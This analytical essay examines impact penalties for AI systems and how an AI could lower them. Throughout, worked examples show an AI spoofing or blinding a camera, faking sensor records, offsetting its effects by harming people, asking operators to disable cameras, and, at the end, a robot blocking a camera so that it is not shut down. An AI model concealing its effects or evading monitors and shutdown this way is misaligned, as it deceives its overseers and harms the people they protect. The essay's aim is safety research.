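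Another commenter, wedrifid, objected that the "background probability" of a hurricane exists only in our ignorance of what will happen. In Yudkowsky's example, the laws of physics produce a hurricane without the sneeze and no hurricane with it. This describes the example fairly, but it doesn't answer Christiano's point, because the penalty depends on what the AI can predict.

wedrifid's second example is harder to dismiss. The oracle works out that its answer amounts to proving a theorem. The theorem will lead to a better understanding of a detail of applied physics, which will lead to a new technology for producing energy and then to one of several very different futures. Refusing to answer might change things even more, because it would show the researchers that the answer was important. Yudkowsky agreed that one predictable effect of this kind was enough to bring back the original problem,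 even if the AI could never predict the weather.

In response, Christiano proposed comparing the two worlds only for the next hour, and only outside the AI's box. The designers would destroy everything in the box except the stored answer, and read it after the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked whether this was any different from giving the AI a goal that ignores everything after an hour, limiting the length of its answer and blowing up the computer. He argued that none of the safety came from measuring impact. Christiano said his proposal was just a formal version of "stay in the box" and that he had continued the debate only to show that chaotic effects were not the obstacle.

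Christiano has the stronger argument about the weather, since nothing in the examples suggests that an AI could know enough about the atmosphere. But if a theorem leads to a new source of energy, that is an ordinary consequence that a capable AI could foresee, and chaos won't obscure it.

Armstrong concluded that the variables in a coarse-grained measure should react unpredictably to small changes but predictably to large ones. For example, an AI whose makers were about to sell shares to the public might be able to predict how the Dow Jones average would respond to news that its first test had succeeded. It would then avoid the penalty by doing nothing. The index's volatility might be harder to predict, which would leave the AI free to act.

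### Knowledge and the world

Yudkowsky objects in Arbital that penalising only foreseeable effects confuses what the AI knows with what happens. He asks whether it is all right to release poisons into the environment "so long as you don't know who gets hurt".

Suppose an average of 80,000 people die in a large city each year, with a standard deviation of 2,000, mostly because some winters are worse than others. An AI then releases a poison that kills another 1,000 people a year. If the totals follow a bell curve, the D for the annual number of deaths is about 0.20, the same as for the hurrying robot's coffee stains. Someone who saw only the total could guess with 60% accuracy whether the AI had released the poison. The usual variation in deaths makes the poison hard to detect, but it still kills 1,000 people a year.

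The harm is even harder to detect if it is divided among many AIs. If each of 1,000 AIs causes one death a year, the D for each is about 0.0002. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they say this patches one problem without proving that there are no others.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that only predictable effects can guide a decision. A person who couldn't have known that a chemical was poisonous could not have taken the deaths into account, and neither could an AI. In the poison example, the AI knows that about 1,000 people will die, even though it doesn't know which ones. A penalty on expected deaths would count all of them. The example is a good objection to measuring harm by how clearly it stands out from the noise, but it doesn't show that an AI should be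 penalised for effects it cannot predict.

Penalising every actual difference would also be worse in one respect, because any action eventually moves all the air in the atmosphere, as Arbital points out. If all of that movement counted, every action might receive the maximum penalty, and an AI would then incur no extra penalty for deliberately aiming a hurricane at a city.

The reply is weaker if the AI can choose how much to know. Suppose an action might change which of two coasts a storm hits, and the AI thinks each coast equally likely whether or not it acts, so D is 0. If a perfect simulation of the storm had a 50% chance of showing that acting would send the storm to the other coast, which would make D 1, running it would raise the expected D from 0 to 0.5. An AI that wanted a low penalty would have a reason not to run the simulation, much as a factory owner might prefer not to test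 a chemical for toxicity.

Armstrong and Levinstein see the AI's limited foresight as an advantage, because it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. But they worry that the AI could change the part of itself that estimates probabilities, since the penalty is calculated from those estimates. They want designers to define the estimator abstractly, rather than as the output of a particular component that the AI could alter.

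### When missing evidence is rewarded

The London example also assumes that nobody removed the evidence on purpose. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 Londoners had large effects on the world, and only one of those 1,000 left no record. Half of the other 99,000 left no record. The chance that someone with no record had a large effect is then about one in 50,000, so the historian can be confident that the person was unimportant.

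Now suppose influential people were rewarded for leaving no record, and 900 of the 1,000 erased every trace of themselves. Then 50,400 people would have no record, and about one in 56 of them would have had a large effect, compared with one in 100 Londoners overall. A missing record, previously strong evidence that someone did not have a large effect, would now be weak evidence that they did.

An impact penalty based on measurements gives an AI a reason to manipulate them. A commenter on Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact* warned him about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone has a reason to manipulate it. Armstrong had acknowledged in the post that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while hardly changing the measurements that reached it. He hoped that a large and varied enough set of measurements would make this too risky to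 try. If he is right, a lack of evidence would still suggest a low impact, because leaving the world alone would be easier for the AI than hiding what it had done.

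## When tampering with the evidence lowers the penalty

Armstrong hoped that hiding an effect would be harder for an AI than leaving the world alone. Whether it is depends on how tampering changes the readings and how much effort it takes compared with behaving well. An example with a single camera shows why some kinds of tampering raise the penalty.

### Unplugging the camera and faking its readings

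Suppose the office replaces its ceiling camera with one that raises an alarm when it detects a spill. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a spill and 0.05 if there isn't, and on 1% of days the camera fails and sends nothing. The robot spills coffee every day if it is on, and nobody spills any if it is off. These numbers are invented, and the later examples build on them.

Each day's reading is "alarm", "quiet" or "blank". With the robot on, the probability of an alarm is 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.9405. The table shows how D and the expected likelihood ratio (Armstrong's 2013 penalty) change when the robot interferes with the camera in different ways.

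| What happens | Alarm | Quiet | Blank | D | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot off (baseline) | 0.0495 | 0.9405 | 0.01 | | |
| Robot spills and leaves the camera alone | 0.9405 | 0.0495 | 0.01 | 0.891 | 17.9 |
| Robot spills and unplugs the camera | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 100 |
| Robot spills and always sends "quiet" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Robot spills and sends baseline readings | 0.0495 | 0.9405 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

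Unplugging the camera is an example of **blinding**, which means stopping an observer from producing informative readings. It hides the coffee but makes the robot easier to detect, because without the robot the camera goes blank on only one day in a hundred. A blank is therefore stronger evidence of the robot than an alarm. This blinding is *one-sided* because the camera goes blank in the world with the robot and works normally in the world without it.

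Sending baseline readings is **spoofing**, which means making an observer report what it would have reported in the baseline. The robot doesn't need to know what the camera would have shown on a particular day, because it can pick readings at random with the baseline probabilities, including occasional false alarms and outages. Even sending "quiet" every time removes more than 90% of D. With several cameras, the robot would also have to keep their fake readings consistent with one another.

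Spoofing lowers every version of the penalty that depends on the camera's readings. Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum difference, for example, is 0.891 if the robot leaves the camera alone, 0.99 if it unplugs the camera and 0 if it spoofs the baseline readings. Their last measure sets a threshold of 10 for the likelihood ratio. An examiner who received only spoofed readings would never reach it, however many they collected, because the ratio would always be 1.

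### When a blank stops counting against the AI

One-sided blinding backfires because blanks are rare in the baseline and the penalty counts them. If either condition fails, unplugging the camera can pay.

Suppose the camera now fails on 10% of days in both worlds. D is then 0.81 if the robot leaves the camera alone and 0.90 if the robot unplugs it. Unplugging gives the higher D at any failure rate, because it always produces a blank, while a camera left alone sometimes fails and sometimes gives the wrong answer. But the expected likelihood ratio is 16.3 if the robot leaves the camera alone and only 10 if it unplugs it. Blanks are now more common than alarms in the baseline, so the robot lowers the ratio by causing a blank.

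Unplugging a camera that fails equally often in both worlds lowers the expected ratio if its failure rate is above 1/χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the working camera's readings in the two worlds. Here χ² is about 17, so the threshold is a failure rate of about 5.9%. A designer who chose the expected ratio because it has no upper limit would therefore also have to keep the cameras reliable.

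Designers could also create the problem by dropping missing readings, as people often do when they analyse data. If they leave the blank out of the sum for D, unplugging the camera cuts D from 0.891 to 0.495. If they leave it out of the expected ratio, a robot that stays in its cupboard all day has an expected ratio of 0.99, and a robot that unplugs the camera has a ratio of 0. Even a robot with nothing to hide would then have a reason to unplug the camera.

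A more careful designer might compare only the days on which the camera worked. If the robot unplugs it every day, there are no days to compare, and a rule that counts missing data as no difference would make the penalty 0. Even with a better rule, the robot could cut the feed only when an alarm was about to sound. All the remaining readings would be "quiet", compared with 95% in the baseline, so D would be 0.05 even though the camera would be blank on 95% of days.

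Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the problem by counting whatever comes down the wire, including silence or static, as a value of the variable. But this doesn't help if the robot uses outages that would have happened anyway. It could wait for the camera to fail, which would take 100 days on average, spill any amount of coffee, and mop the floor before the camera came back. The readings would have the same probabilities in both worlds, so D would be 0.

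A robot could cause a few extra outages instead of waiting for them to happen. Raising the failure rate from 1% to 2% would double its opportunities, while D would be only 0.01 and the expected ratio only 1.01 for each day. But if the penalty covers a long period, the expected ratios of independent readings multiply, and after a year of extra outages the expected ratio would be about 39.

### Losing the evidence in both worlds

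In *two-sided* blinding, the camera is dark whether or not the robot is on. Every reading is then blank in both worlds, so D is 0 and the expected ratio is 1, however much coffee is on the floor.

A theorem called the **data processing inequality** may seem to show that destroying evidence always makes the robot harder to detect. Let P and Q be the probability distributions of some evidence given X and given not-X, and let K be a procedure that turns the evidence into a reading, possibly with some randomness. The inequality is

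D(KP, KQ) ≤ D(P, Q),

where KP and KQ are the distributions of the readings. In other words, processing the evidence in the same way in both worlds cannot make the worlds easier to tell apart. Han (2021), in *Lecture 3*, states it for a whole family of measures that includes both D and the chi-squared divergence.

The camera is a procedure of this kind. The floor has a D of 1, since a spill always happens with the robot on and never with it off, and the camera's errors and failures reduce this to 0.891. If grease on the lens changed the alarm probabilities to 0.7 after a spill and 0.3 otherwise, whether the robot was on or off, D would fall to 0.396. The theorem also applies to any later analysis of the readings, so if the robot has spoofed them perfectly, no analysis of those readings can detect the spoofing.

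But the inequality requires the same K in both worlds. If the robot unplugs the camera, the readings given X come from a different procedure than the readings given not-X. When the procedures differ, D can go up, as it does with unplugging, or down, as it does with spoofing. Treating the plug as part of the evidence would restore a single procedure, since "show the floor if plugged in, otherwise show nothing" is the same rule in both worlds. The inequality would then hold, but it would guarantee only that D cannot exceed 1.

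Two-sided blinding is possible even though the AI is off in the baseline and cannot unplug anything there, because the two worlds share everything that happened before the signal was sent. If the managers turn off the camera in the morning and send the signal at noon, the camera is dark in both worlds.

Operators might do this on purpose. Armstrong and Levinstein's sealed box, for example, hides its contents in both worlds. This is harmless if the box contains only a computer. But if the managers make the whole office private while the robot works, the penalty no longer covers anything the robot does to the floor.

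An AI could influence such a decision before it is switched on if an earlier version of it advised the managers, or if the managers plan around how they expect it to behave. Suppose last month's robot kept stopping whenever the camera was pointed at it, and the managers removed the camera to get their coffee. Last month's penalty might have counted the removal as an effect of the robot. This month's penalty would not, because the camera is now missing from the baseline too. Last month's robot would have a reason to get the camera removed only if it cared about what happened this month, as it might if it had a lasting goal.

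The AI can also change the baseline through its output channel, because the penalty takes the AI's message as given in both worlds. If the message is "please switch off the cameras for maintenance", the penalty compares two worlds in which people received that message and switched off the cameras. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* called this a "perverse incentive" for the AI to use its message to expand what it can do unobserved, and gave the example of the comet dust that hides the Earth. Restricting the message to coordinates, as Armstrong suggested, would rule out the maintenance request but not the dust cloud.

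Repeated attempts to start the AI also weaken the comparison. Suppose the engineers notice when the signal fails, and 90% of the time they start the robot before the camera takes its reading. The baseline is then mostly a world with a running robot, and every D is a tenth as large. Spilling coffee in view of the camera has a D of 0.089, and unplugging the camera has a D of 0.099. Unplugging still scores worse, but the robot has little reason to avoid either.

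Even if the AI has no influence on the baseline, the cause of the failed signal might affect it. Suppose half of all signal failures come from power cuts that also shut down the camera because of how the two happen to be wired, and that there is no power cut when the signal gets through. The camera is then blank about half the time given not-X. D is 0.916 if the robot spills coffee and leaves the camera alone, but only 0.495 if it unplugs the camera.

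Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that, instead of using ordinary conditional probability, designers could compare X with an imagined world in which the signal fails and nothing else changes. That would remove the benefit from power cuts, because imagining a blocked signal doesn't require imagining a power cut. A source of noise that affects only the signal, such as their unstable gas, would also remove that benefit.

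### Accepting the penalty, taking care or concealing

A lower penalty is not enough to make tampering worthwhile, because tampering takes effort and so does working carefully. Suppose the robot's task score runs from 0 to 10, and it gets 10 for delivering all the coffee. It can do so in three ways:

- **Accept the penalty.** The robot hurries, spills coffee and leaves the camera alone. This costs μD.
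- **Take care.** The robot works slowly enough not to spill anything. This costs k points of task score and leaves a distinguishability of δ, so the total cost is k + μδ.
- **Conceal.** The robot hurries, spills coffee and spoofs the camera. This costs c points and leaves a distinguishability of ε, so the total cost is c + με.

Let D = 0.891, k = 3, δ = 0, c = 1 and ε = 0.3. This ε would fit a fake feed that failed about one day in three and let the true readings through.

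| Weight μ | Accept | Take care | Conceal | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 3 | 1.3 | Accept |
| 5 | 4.46 | 3 | 2.5 | Conceal |
| 10 | 8.91 | 3 | 4 | Take care |

The robot switches from accepting to concealing when μ reaches about 1.7, and from concealing to taking care when μ reaches about 6.7. If it could not reach the camera, it would start taking care at about 3.4. Designers therefore need almost twice the weight to make the robot take care when it can conceal.

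It also makes the results of raising μ misleading. At μ = 1, the alarm sounds on 94% of days. At μ = 5, it sounds on 35% of days, and the designers might conclude that the penalty has removed most of the spills, although the robot still spills coffee every day. If the fake feed never failed, the alarm rate would fall to 5%, the same as if the robot had learned to be careful.

Starting with a high μ and lowering it has a similar danger, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn against it. In this example, the designers would find a careful robot at μ = 10 and might lower the weight further, hoping for faster deliveries. Below 6.7, the robot would deliver faster, but it would also leave the floor wet and fake the picture. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* thought that an AI might refuse to work at first so that its operators would keep lowering the weight for the next version. Armstrong replied that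 his methods for blocking tacit deals between AIs could prevent this.

With a perfect fake, ε is 0, so the robot incurs no penalty when it conceals, and its total loss is 1 at every weight μ. It begins to conceal when μ is about 1.1, and no larger weight makes it switch to taking care, because the loss from taking care is always 3.

More generally, if ε is smaller than D, there is some μ at which the robot conceals whenever

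c / (D − ε) < k / (D − δ).

Each side of the condition is how much the robot gives up to remove one unit of distinguishability, which here is 1.69 for concealing and 3.37 for taking care. The weight μ doesn't appear in the condition, so designers can't rule out concealment at every weight by choosing μ. To do that, they have to change these amounts. Raising c from 1 to 2, cutting k from 3 to 1.5, or making the fake unreliable enough that ε was 0.6 would each be just enough to stop the robot from concealing at any weight.

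A higher weight can turn a careful robot into a deceptive one. This happens if careful work leaves more evidence than a good fake, perhaps because people notice the coffee arriving on a trolley. Let δ be 0.1, ε be 0 and c be 3.5, with the other numbers unchanged. The robot spills coffee and accepts the penalty if μ is below 3.8, and takes care if μ is between 3.8 and 5. Above 5, it spills coffee again and conceals it, because the penalty on the harmless traces of careful work makes taking care worse for the robot than concealing a spill.

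Armstrong expected that a varied enough set of measurements would make c very large, or keep ε high even after the AI had done its best to conceal its impact. That seems reasonable if the AI would have to fake observations of a whole planet, but much less so if it only has to fake the feed from a single camera.

### What economists know about avoiding fines

Economists have studied almost the same choice in people who might break the law. An early conclusion, associated with Gary Becker, was that governments can deter crime most efficiently with large fines and a small chance of catching each offender. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) adds the possibility that offenders spend money to reduce their chance of being caught. Because this spending is a cost, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

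Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, write the offender's problem as choosing an amount of avoidance, x, to minimise

p(e, x)s + x.

Here s is the fine, e is the authorities' enforcement effort, and p is the probability of being caught, which falls as x rises. This has the same form as c + με, with the fine in place of μ and the probability of being caught in place of ε, except that the offender chooses how much to spend on avoidance rather than buying one fake at a fixed price. At the best x, one more dollar of avoidance reduces the expected fine by exactly one dollar. If the fine goes up while enforcement stays the same, a further dollar saves more than it costs, so the offender hides more. Friehe and Miceli credit this result to Malik.

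The robot's version is easy to calculate if each point of task score given up for concealment reduces the remaining distinguishability by the same proportion. Suppose that giving up x points reduces D from 0.891 to 0.891e^−x. For any penalty weight μ above 1.12, the robot does best by giving up ln(0.891μ) points, which leaves a distinguishability of 1/μ. The penalty is then μ × 1/μ = 1 for every weight in that range.

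| Weight μ | Effort spent on concealment | Distinguishability left | Penalty paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 0.125 | 1 |

As μ rises from 2 to 8, the robot puts more than three times as much into hiding, incurs the same penalty and spills the same amount of coffee. It switches to careful work, which still loses it 3 points, only when μ exceeds about 8.3.

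Severe punishment can also increase crime in some of these models. In Friehe and Miceli's model, this happens only if the authorities cut enforcement enough when the fine goes up. If enforcement stays the same, a higher fine always makes crime less attractive, even after offenders adjust their avoidance. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, also find that tougher punishment or enforcement may increase crime when avoidance is possible. The robot that gives up careful work above μ = 5 responds similarly to a higher penalty, but it does so because an impact penalty, unlike a fine, which usually applies only to offences, also applies to the harmless traces of good behaviour.

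Nussim and Tabbach find that making lawful alternatives more attractive reduces both crime and avoidance. For the robot, this means lowering k, the points it loses by working carefully, perhaps by giving it a cup with a lid. This seems the most dependable remedy, because it works even if the fake is perfect. If the lid brought k below 1 point, the robot would have no reason to touch the camera.

Designers could instead make concealment harder. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, compare punishing avoidance after the event with regulating it in advance, for example by taxing it. They conclude that regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid detection. The equivalent for the robot would be a camera it cannot reach.

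The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argues in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that punishing concealment is less straightforward, because a penalty for a cover-up discourages the cover-up but also encourages anyone who still attempts one to hide it. Suppose spending an extra $1,000 on hiding a cover-up lowers the chance of punishment for the cover-up by two percentage points, but raises the chance of punishment for hiding it by one point. If the fine for each is $400,000, the expected saving in fines is $4,000. Raising both fines to $1 million increases the saving to $10,000, which makes hiding the cover-up even more worthwhile.

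Courts also treat missing evidence as a sign of guilt, which is similar to counting a blank toward the penalty. Sanchirico describes a fraud case in which the bank Morgan Stanley failed to hand over emails. The judge first made the bank prove that it had not helped with the fraud, and later told the jury to assume that it had. Sanchirico argues that such sanctions still encourage people to hide their tampering, because they apply only if somebody detects it. They even make the problem worse, because in effect they punish hiding the tampering less than the tampering itself. The robot has a similar incentive, because counting blanks penalizes it for unplugging the camera but not for sending convincing fake readings.

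The robot's case differs from the bank's because a court has to discover tampering before it can punish it, whereas the robot calculates its own penalty and knows what it plans to do. Designers could therefore penalize any plan that interferes with the camera, even if nobody would find out, so that hiding the interference would gain the robot nothing. But they would have to define interference well enough to cover everything from cutting a cable to persuading a manager to move the camera. They would again be listing forbidden actions, which the impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary, although a list that protects one camera would be shorter than a list of every possible harm.

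Sanchirico prefers to design investigations so that cover-ups are hard to carry out. A successful liar has to find the contradictory witnesses and check the train timetables before the investigator does, and Sanchirico estimates that the liar probably spends at least an hour for every hour the investigator spends. *Detection Avoidance* proposes methods that exploit people's poor memories and the difficulty of keeping a group of conspirators together. A very capable AI might have an excellent memory and need no accomplices, so designers could not count on either weakness to keep c high.

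## Ways of making the two worlds look alike

Critics of impact penalties have imagined cheating on a much larger scale than faking a camera feed. In some of their thought experiments, the AI changes the record that observers would consult. In others, it changes the world so that even an accurate record would show nothing unusual, or it changes the standard of comparison. A fix for one of these often does nothing to prevent the others.

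### Altering the record

The most obvious way to make the two worlds look alike is to subvert the sensors, which defeats any penalty based on a list of instrument readings. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* expected the AI to demolish or subvert the sensors around its paperclip. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* explained why readings are hard to avoid. If designers want to track the iron in the Earth's atmosphere, they can link a variable in the AI's program only to sensors, not to the iron atoms themselves. The AI could then take over the sensors or alter itself to believe they showed the right value.

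Armstrong agreed that his method would probably fail if the AI had no decent picture of the world. But he thought he could define iron in terms of basic physics within a few weeks, and that defining "the Earth's atmosphere" would take little more than a sensible definition of position. One critic had argued that anyone who could make an AI track the iron itself would already have done much of what is needed to point it at human preferences. Armstrong disagreed, because iron is far easier to define than love. If he is right, the AI gains nothing by faking readings. The coffee robot would calculate its penalty from its forecast for the floor, and it would still forecast a wet floor even if it played old footage to the cameras.

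Armstrong also relied on the number of variables to make faking difficult. His grouping treats two worlds as different if they disagree on a single item, so he would not accept a report that every camera was clear except camera 5, "which is broken for some reason". D for the whole list can never be lower than D for any one item on it. An AI that fakes the record therefore has to fake every item at once, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect this to get harder rapidly as designers add variables.

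Armstrong said he wouldn't know where to begin looking for a loophole in a few million such constraints. A commenter replied that this didn't count in the design's favour and suggested an experiment in which a group of people writes the constraints and a much more intelligent person tries to get round them. The commenter guessed that each attempt would have about a 1% chance of success and that someone who tried every few days would succeed within a year. If the 1% guess is right, one attempt every three days would give about a 70% chance of at least one success in a year. An AI could make its attempts while planning, and nobody would see the failures.

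Hiding the Earth behind comet dust, an idea from the comments on *Reduced impact AI*, is an attack on the future slice. Like a shell of mirrors, the dust stops escaping light from carrying away a true record. The AI would have to hide the mirrors but not the dust, because the coordinates it sends to the laser produce the same cloud in both worlds.

The commenter who thought of the dust also found a weakness in Armstrong's plan to make the data more precise further from the Earth. If the data could misplace a star on the far side of the galaxy by a metre, they could misplace a person on Earth by much more. An AI behind the dust would have to restore only the part of the universe that the examiner's data described most coarsely. Armstrong left the problem open. Other commenters raised the separate problem that an AI could attack the examiner's reasoning instead of its data.

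Yudkowsky's pink cars example is harder to classify. If the penalty depends on what people report, an AI that obscures their vision is blinding its observers. But an owner who sees a pink car may also call the police and have it repainted, which changes the world further, so even a penalty that measured the world directly would fall if the AI kept the owner from noticing. So Arbital lists the obscured vision alongside a cheat that involves no observers, in which an AI kills people to keep the death rate level.

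### Altering the world

That second cheat is offsetting, which means acting after an effect to make the world resemble the baseline again. Offsetting and concealment can lower D by the same amount, but they leave the world in different states. The example here is the original coffee robot with a perfect camera. When the robot is off, people carry their own coffee and leave a stain on one day in ten. The table compares D for the camera with D for a visitor who looks at the floor in person.

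| Plan | Days with a stain | D, camera | D, visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill every day | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spill every day and play baseline footage | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Spill every day and mop up nine times in ten | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Never spill | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Never spill, but pour coffee on the floor one day in ten | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The visitor discovers that the footage is fake but finds no sign of the mopping, because the floor is as clean as it would have been without the robot. Extra observers therefore make concealment harder, but they can only force an AI that offsets its effects to do so more thoroughly.

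Offsetting can also be good, as when the robot mops up its spills, or bad, as when it pours coffee on a clean floor. D counts improvements as differences, so a robot that keeps the floor cleaner than people would has a reason to dirty it. If μ is 2, pouring the coffee saves the robot 0.2 points.

Arbital describes the same problem with an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the Earth's annual death statistics constant. In the city from the poison example, a cure that saved 20,000 of the 80,000 people who die each year would bring D for the annual number of deaths close to 1, and killing 20,000 others would bring it back to 0.

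This defeats a coarse-grained measure that includes total deaths but not their causes. If the list also included deaths by cause, it would show fewer deaths from cancer and more from something else, and D would stay high. The AI could then restore the figures only by letting people die of cancer after all. With a sufficiently detailed list, offsetting the task's results is almost the same as not doing the task.

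Designers could remove this incentive by taking the cure as given in both worlds, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with successful stock market advice. The penalty would then compare the AI's world with one in which somebody found a cure by luck. Fewer people would die in that world too, so killing people would raise the penalty. The same method might deal with the self-replicating nanomachines in Arbital's pink paint. If cars that turned pink without the AI would nearly always have ordinary paint on them, the nanomachines would still count toward the penalty. But it is hard to think of an ordinary reason for every car in the world to turn pink, and the most likely explanation without this AI might be another AI that also used nanomachines. This is a good reason to follow Armstrong and Levinstein's advice and use the method only for results that could plausibly happen anyway.

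Arbital also considers penalising only consequences that are unusual for the task. If the task is to paint a car pink, people noticing the change would go unpenalised because most ways of painting the car have that effect, but releasing replicating machines would be penalised. However, this rule would not penalise a leak typical of shutting down a nuclear plant, even though people would want the AI to take special care to prevent one. Arbital's fallback is for the AI to show its operators a plan's effects in order of size and let them approve the acceptable ones. An AI optimising for a low penalty might then try to influence what they approve.

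#### Restoring the world after 49 years

The AI that acts freely for 49 years and restores everything in the final year is an extreme case of offsetting. It exploits the fact that the future slice covers only one date. Armstrong cited human society and escaping light in his reply, which addressed how difficult this would be. Whether a perfect restoration is possible depends on the physics.

A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested studying impact in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The AI would control a five-by-five patch of cells, and its impact would be the number of cells that differed from a run without it. Armstrong pointed out that the game is not reversible, since different boards can lead to the same later board. For example, a single live cell with no neighbours dies at the next step and leaves nothing behind. An AI could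 therefore do something useful and still leave the board exactly as it would have been without the AI a million steps later.

In reversible, deterministic physics, two different pasts can never lead to exactly the same state. An examiner with perfect data could therefore detect the AI however much it cleaned up after itself. But Armstrong adds noise to the data, so the AI could avoid detection by restoring the world closely enough that the noise hides any remaining differences.

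The AI might also restore nearly everything but leave a small bias, such as a slightly higher chance that people will later build a certain kind of AI. The commenter on *Reduced impact AI* who described the 49 years suggested a second slice at year 60, because a bias too small to detect at year 50 might have grown by then.

#### Florida and the cost of cancelling an effect

Yudkowsky objected to *The mathematics of reduced impact* on the general ground that an AI with a huge penalty on changes to the world "will exert lots and lots of power" to keep the world on its old course. In one example he imagined, an oracle's answer prevents a hurricane, so the oracle destroys Florida to make up for it. In another, the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the oracle goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

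Before arguing that the oracle could not predict the hurricane, Christiano replied more simply that the AI can always do nothing, so designers need a penalty that exceeds the whole task score whenever the AI uses nanotechnology on a massive scale. Such a penalty is easier to design if it counts the machinery as well as its results.

Another commenter asked why the oracle wouldn't turn itself off, since cancelling an effect would take enormous resources and so change the world even more. One answer was that the penalty applies to the net difference, so it permits any action that cancels more difference than it adds. The other was that turning itself off would also have consequences, because the disappointed researchers would probably build a different AI.

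The second answer has a remedy, which is to let a random event sometimes replace the oracle's answer with a blank, and to use the world in which that happens as the baseline. If the oracle chooses to send a blank and leaves no trace of its reasoning, the researchers react just as they would in the baseline, and the penalty is 0. The oracle can therefore always avoid a penalty by sending a blank, but it earns nothing by doing so, and it can score nearly 1 if it answers and then destroys Florida convincingly enough.

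Armstrong's rule of penalising the largest deviation at any moment would catch the AI that runs free for 49 years, but it might not stop the oracle from destroying Florida at the hour when the hurricane would have struck. Apart from the oracle's escape and preparations, the world might never look very different.

#### Which baseline rewards offsetting

Naiff and Goel trace the offsetting problem to the baseline in which the agent never acted. Under that baseline, an effect keeps adding to the penalty until the agent reverses it, even if the effect is old or reversing it does harm. The agent may have caused the effect before it had an impact penalty, or because the task justified it. Arbital lists some of the stranger results, including an AI that edits its programmers so they behave as they would have without it, and one that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies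 on its expected course.

Naiff and Goel want to keep some offsetting. For example, a robot that opens the door to fetch groceries should close it before leaving. They worry more about reversing old changes, because other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

Designers could compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The baseline would then include everything the agent had already done, so the agent would have no reason to reverse old effects, even when that would be useful, such as by closing a door it had opened. As a compromise, the agent could choose a plan for a fixed period and compare it with inaction over that period. It would then gain only from offsetting effects within the period, but the penalty would miss any harm that came later.

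### Altering the comparison

An AI can also leave its own effects visible and change what the designers compare them with. In Armstrong's 2014 test, clippy passes if it is no easier to detect than run-e, the program that calculates the digits of e. He noticed that clippy could expand, find out whether run-e had been on, and spread that information across the universe along with its paperclips. Both programs would then be equally easy to detect, so clippy would pass despite its enormous impact.

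Armstrong suggested counting only independent evidence, meaning evidence for run-e that is not also evidence for clippy. A universe full of messages about run-e would be strong evidence for clippy, so the messages wouldn't count. He thought the idea needed more work.

Suppose run-e has a 50% chance of coming on and clippy a 99% chance, and that Alice and Bob are equally likely to win an election without clippy. Clippy secretly makes Alice win if run-e was on and Bob win if it wasn't. Alice's victory is no evidence for clippy, since she wins half the time with or without it. But she wins with probability 0.995 if run-e was on and 0.005 if it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 199. An examiner who understood clippy's plan could therefore pass Armstrong's threshold of 90 just by reading in an old newspaper who won.

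Designers could prevent both cheats by measuring how detectable run-e would be in a world where clippy never turned on. Clippy could not spread news or fix elections in that world, so it could not lower the standard.

Almost every measure in this family compares the world with a baseline in which the AI does not act, and a backup AI can make the two look alike. Arbital, which credits the problem to Armstrong, describes two AIs that share a task. If one fails to act, the other does all the work. Each therefore reasons that the world would be nearly the same without it and assigns itself almost no impact.

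If either AI alone would transform the world, and each AI's signal fails independently one time in a million, the transformation is certain when the first AI is on and has a probability of 0.999999 when it is off. D for the first AI is therefore one in a million, and the same is true of the second. D for the pair is 1 when compared with a world in which both stayed off.

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to make each AI indifferent to the others would solve this version. Each AI would calculate its penalty as if the other were off, so D would be 1 for any plan to transform the world. But the designers would have to know which other AIs to exclude. In a second version from Arbital, the AI builds its own backup during one task. The backup already exists when the next task begins, so it does the work even in a baseline where the AI does nothing from then on.

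The designers could make the AI count later consequences when it decides whether to build the backup. Arbital warns that the AI would then try to reduce its total impact over all its future tasks. It might build a system to control the weather so that its later actions disturbed the weather less, or persuade its programmers to give it tasks with smaller effects.

Even engineers who try again after a failed start provide a backup AI. Waiting longer before the second attempt may not help. If they would start a replacement after a year, the first AI could build a device that does nothing until the second year, expecting its replacement to build the same device. The penalty would be low because both AIs would be equally destructive. If the first AI expected a careful replacement, the device would make the two worlds differ and the penalty would be high. The same penalty can therefore lead to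 restraint or destruction, depending on what each AI expects the other to do.

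## Formal models and experiments with an agent that can affect an observer

Researchers have built several small models in which an agent does better by misleading an observer or by waiting until nobody is watching. None of the models includes an impact penalty. Their agents try to avoid a shutdown, earn a better rating or help a person, so the results apply to impact penalties only where a penalty would depend on an observer's readings in a similar way.

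### A robot that blocks the camera

In 2015 Armstrong described a robot that pushes six blocks around a small grid with a hole in one corner. The programmers want exactly one block in the hole. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole, and a simple controller turns the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block there.

The programmers meant to give the robot a reward of 1 for finishing, however many blocks it had pushed in. But because of noise, each block in the hole has only a 99% chance of triggering the reward. The expected reward is 0.99 for one block, 0.9999 for two and almost exactly 1 for six. The robot can gain this extra expected reward by blocking the camera's view with one block, pushing the other five into the hole, and then pushing in the block that was in front of the camera. The camera then shows a block in the hole and the controller turns the robot off, as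 the programmers intended.

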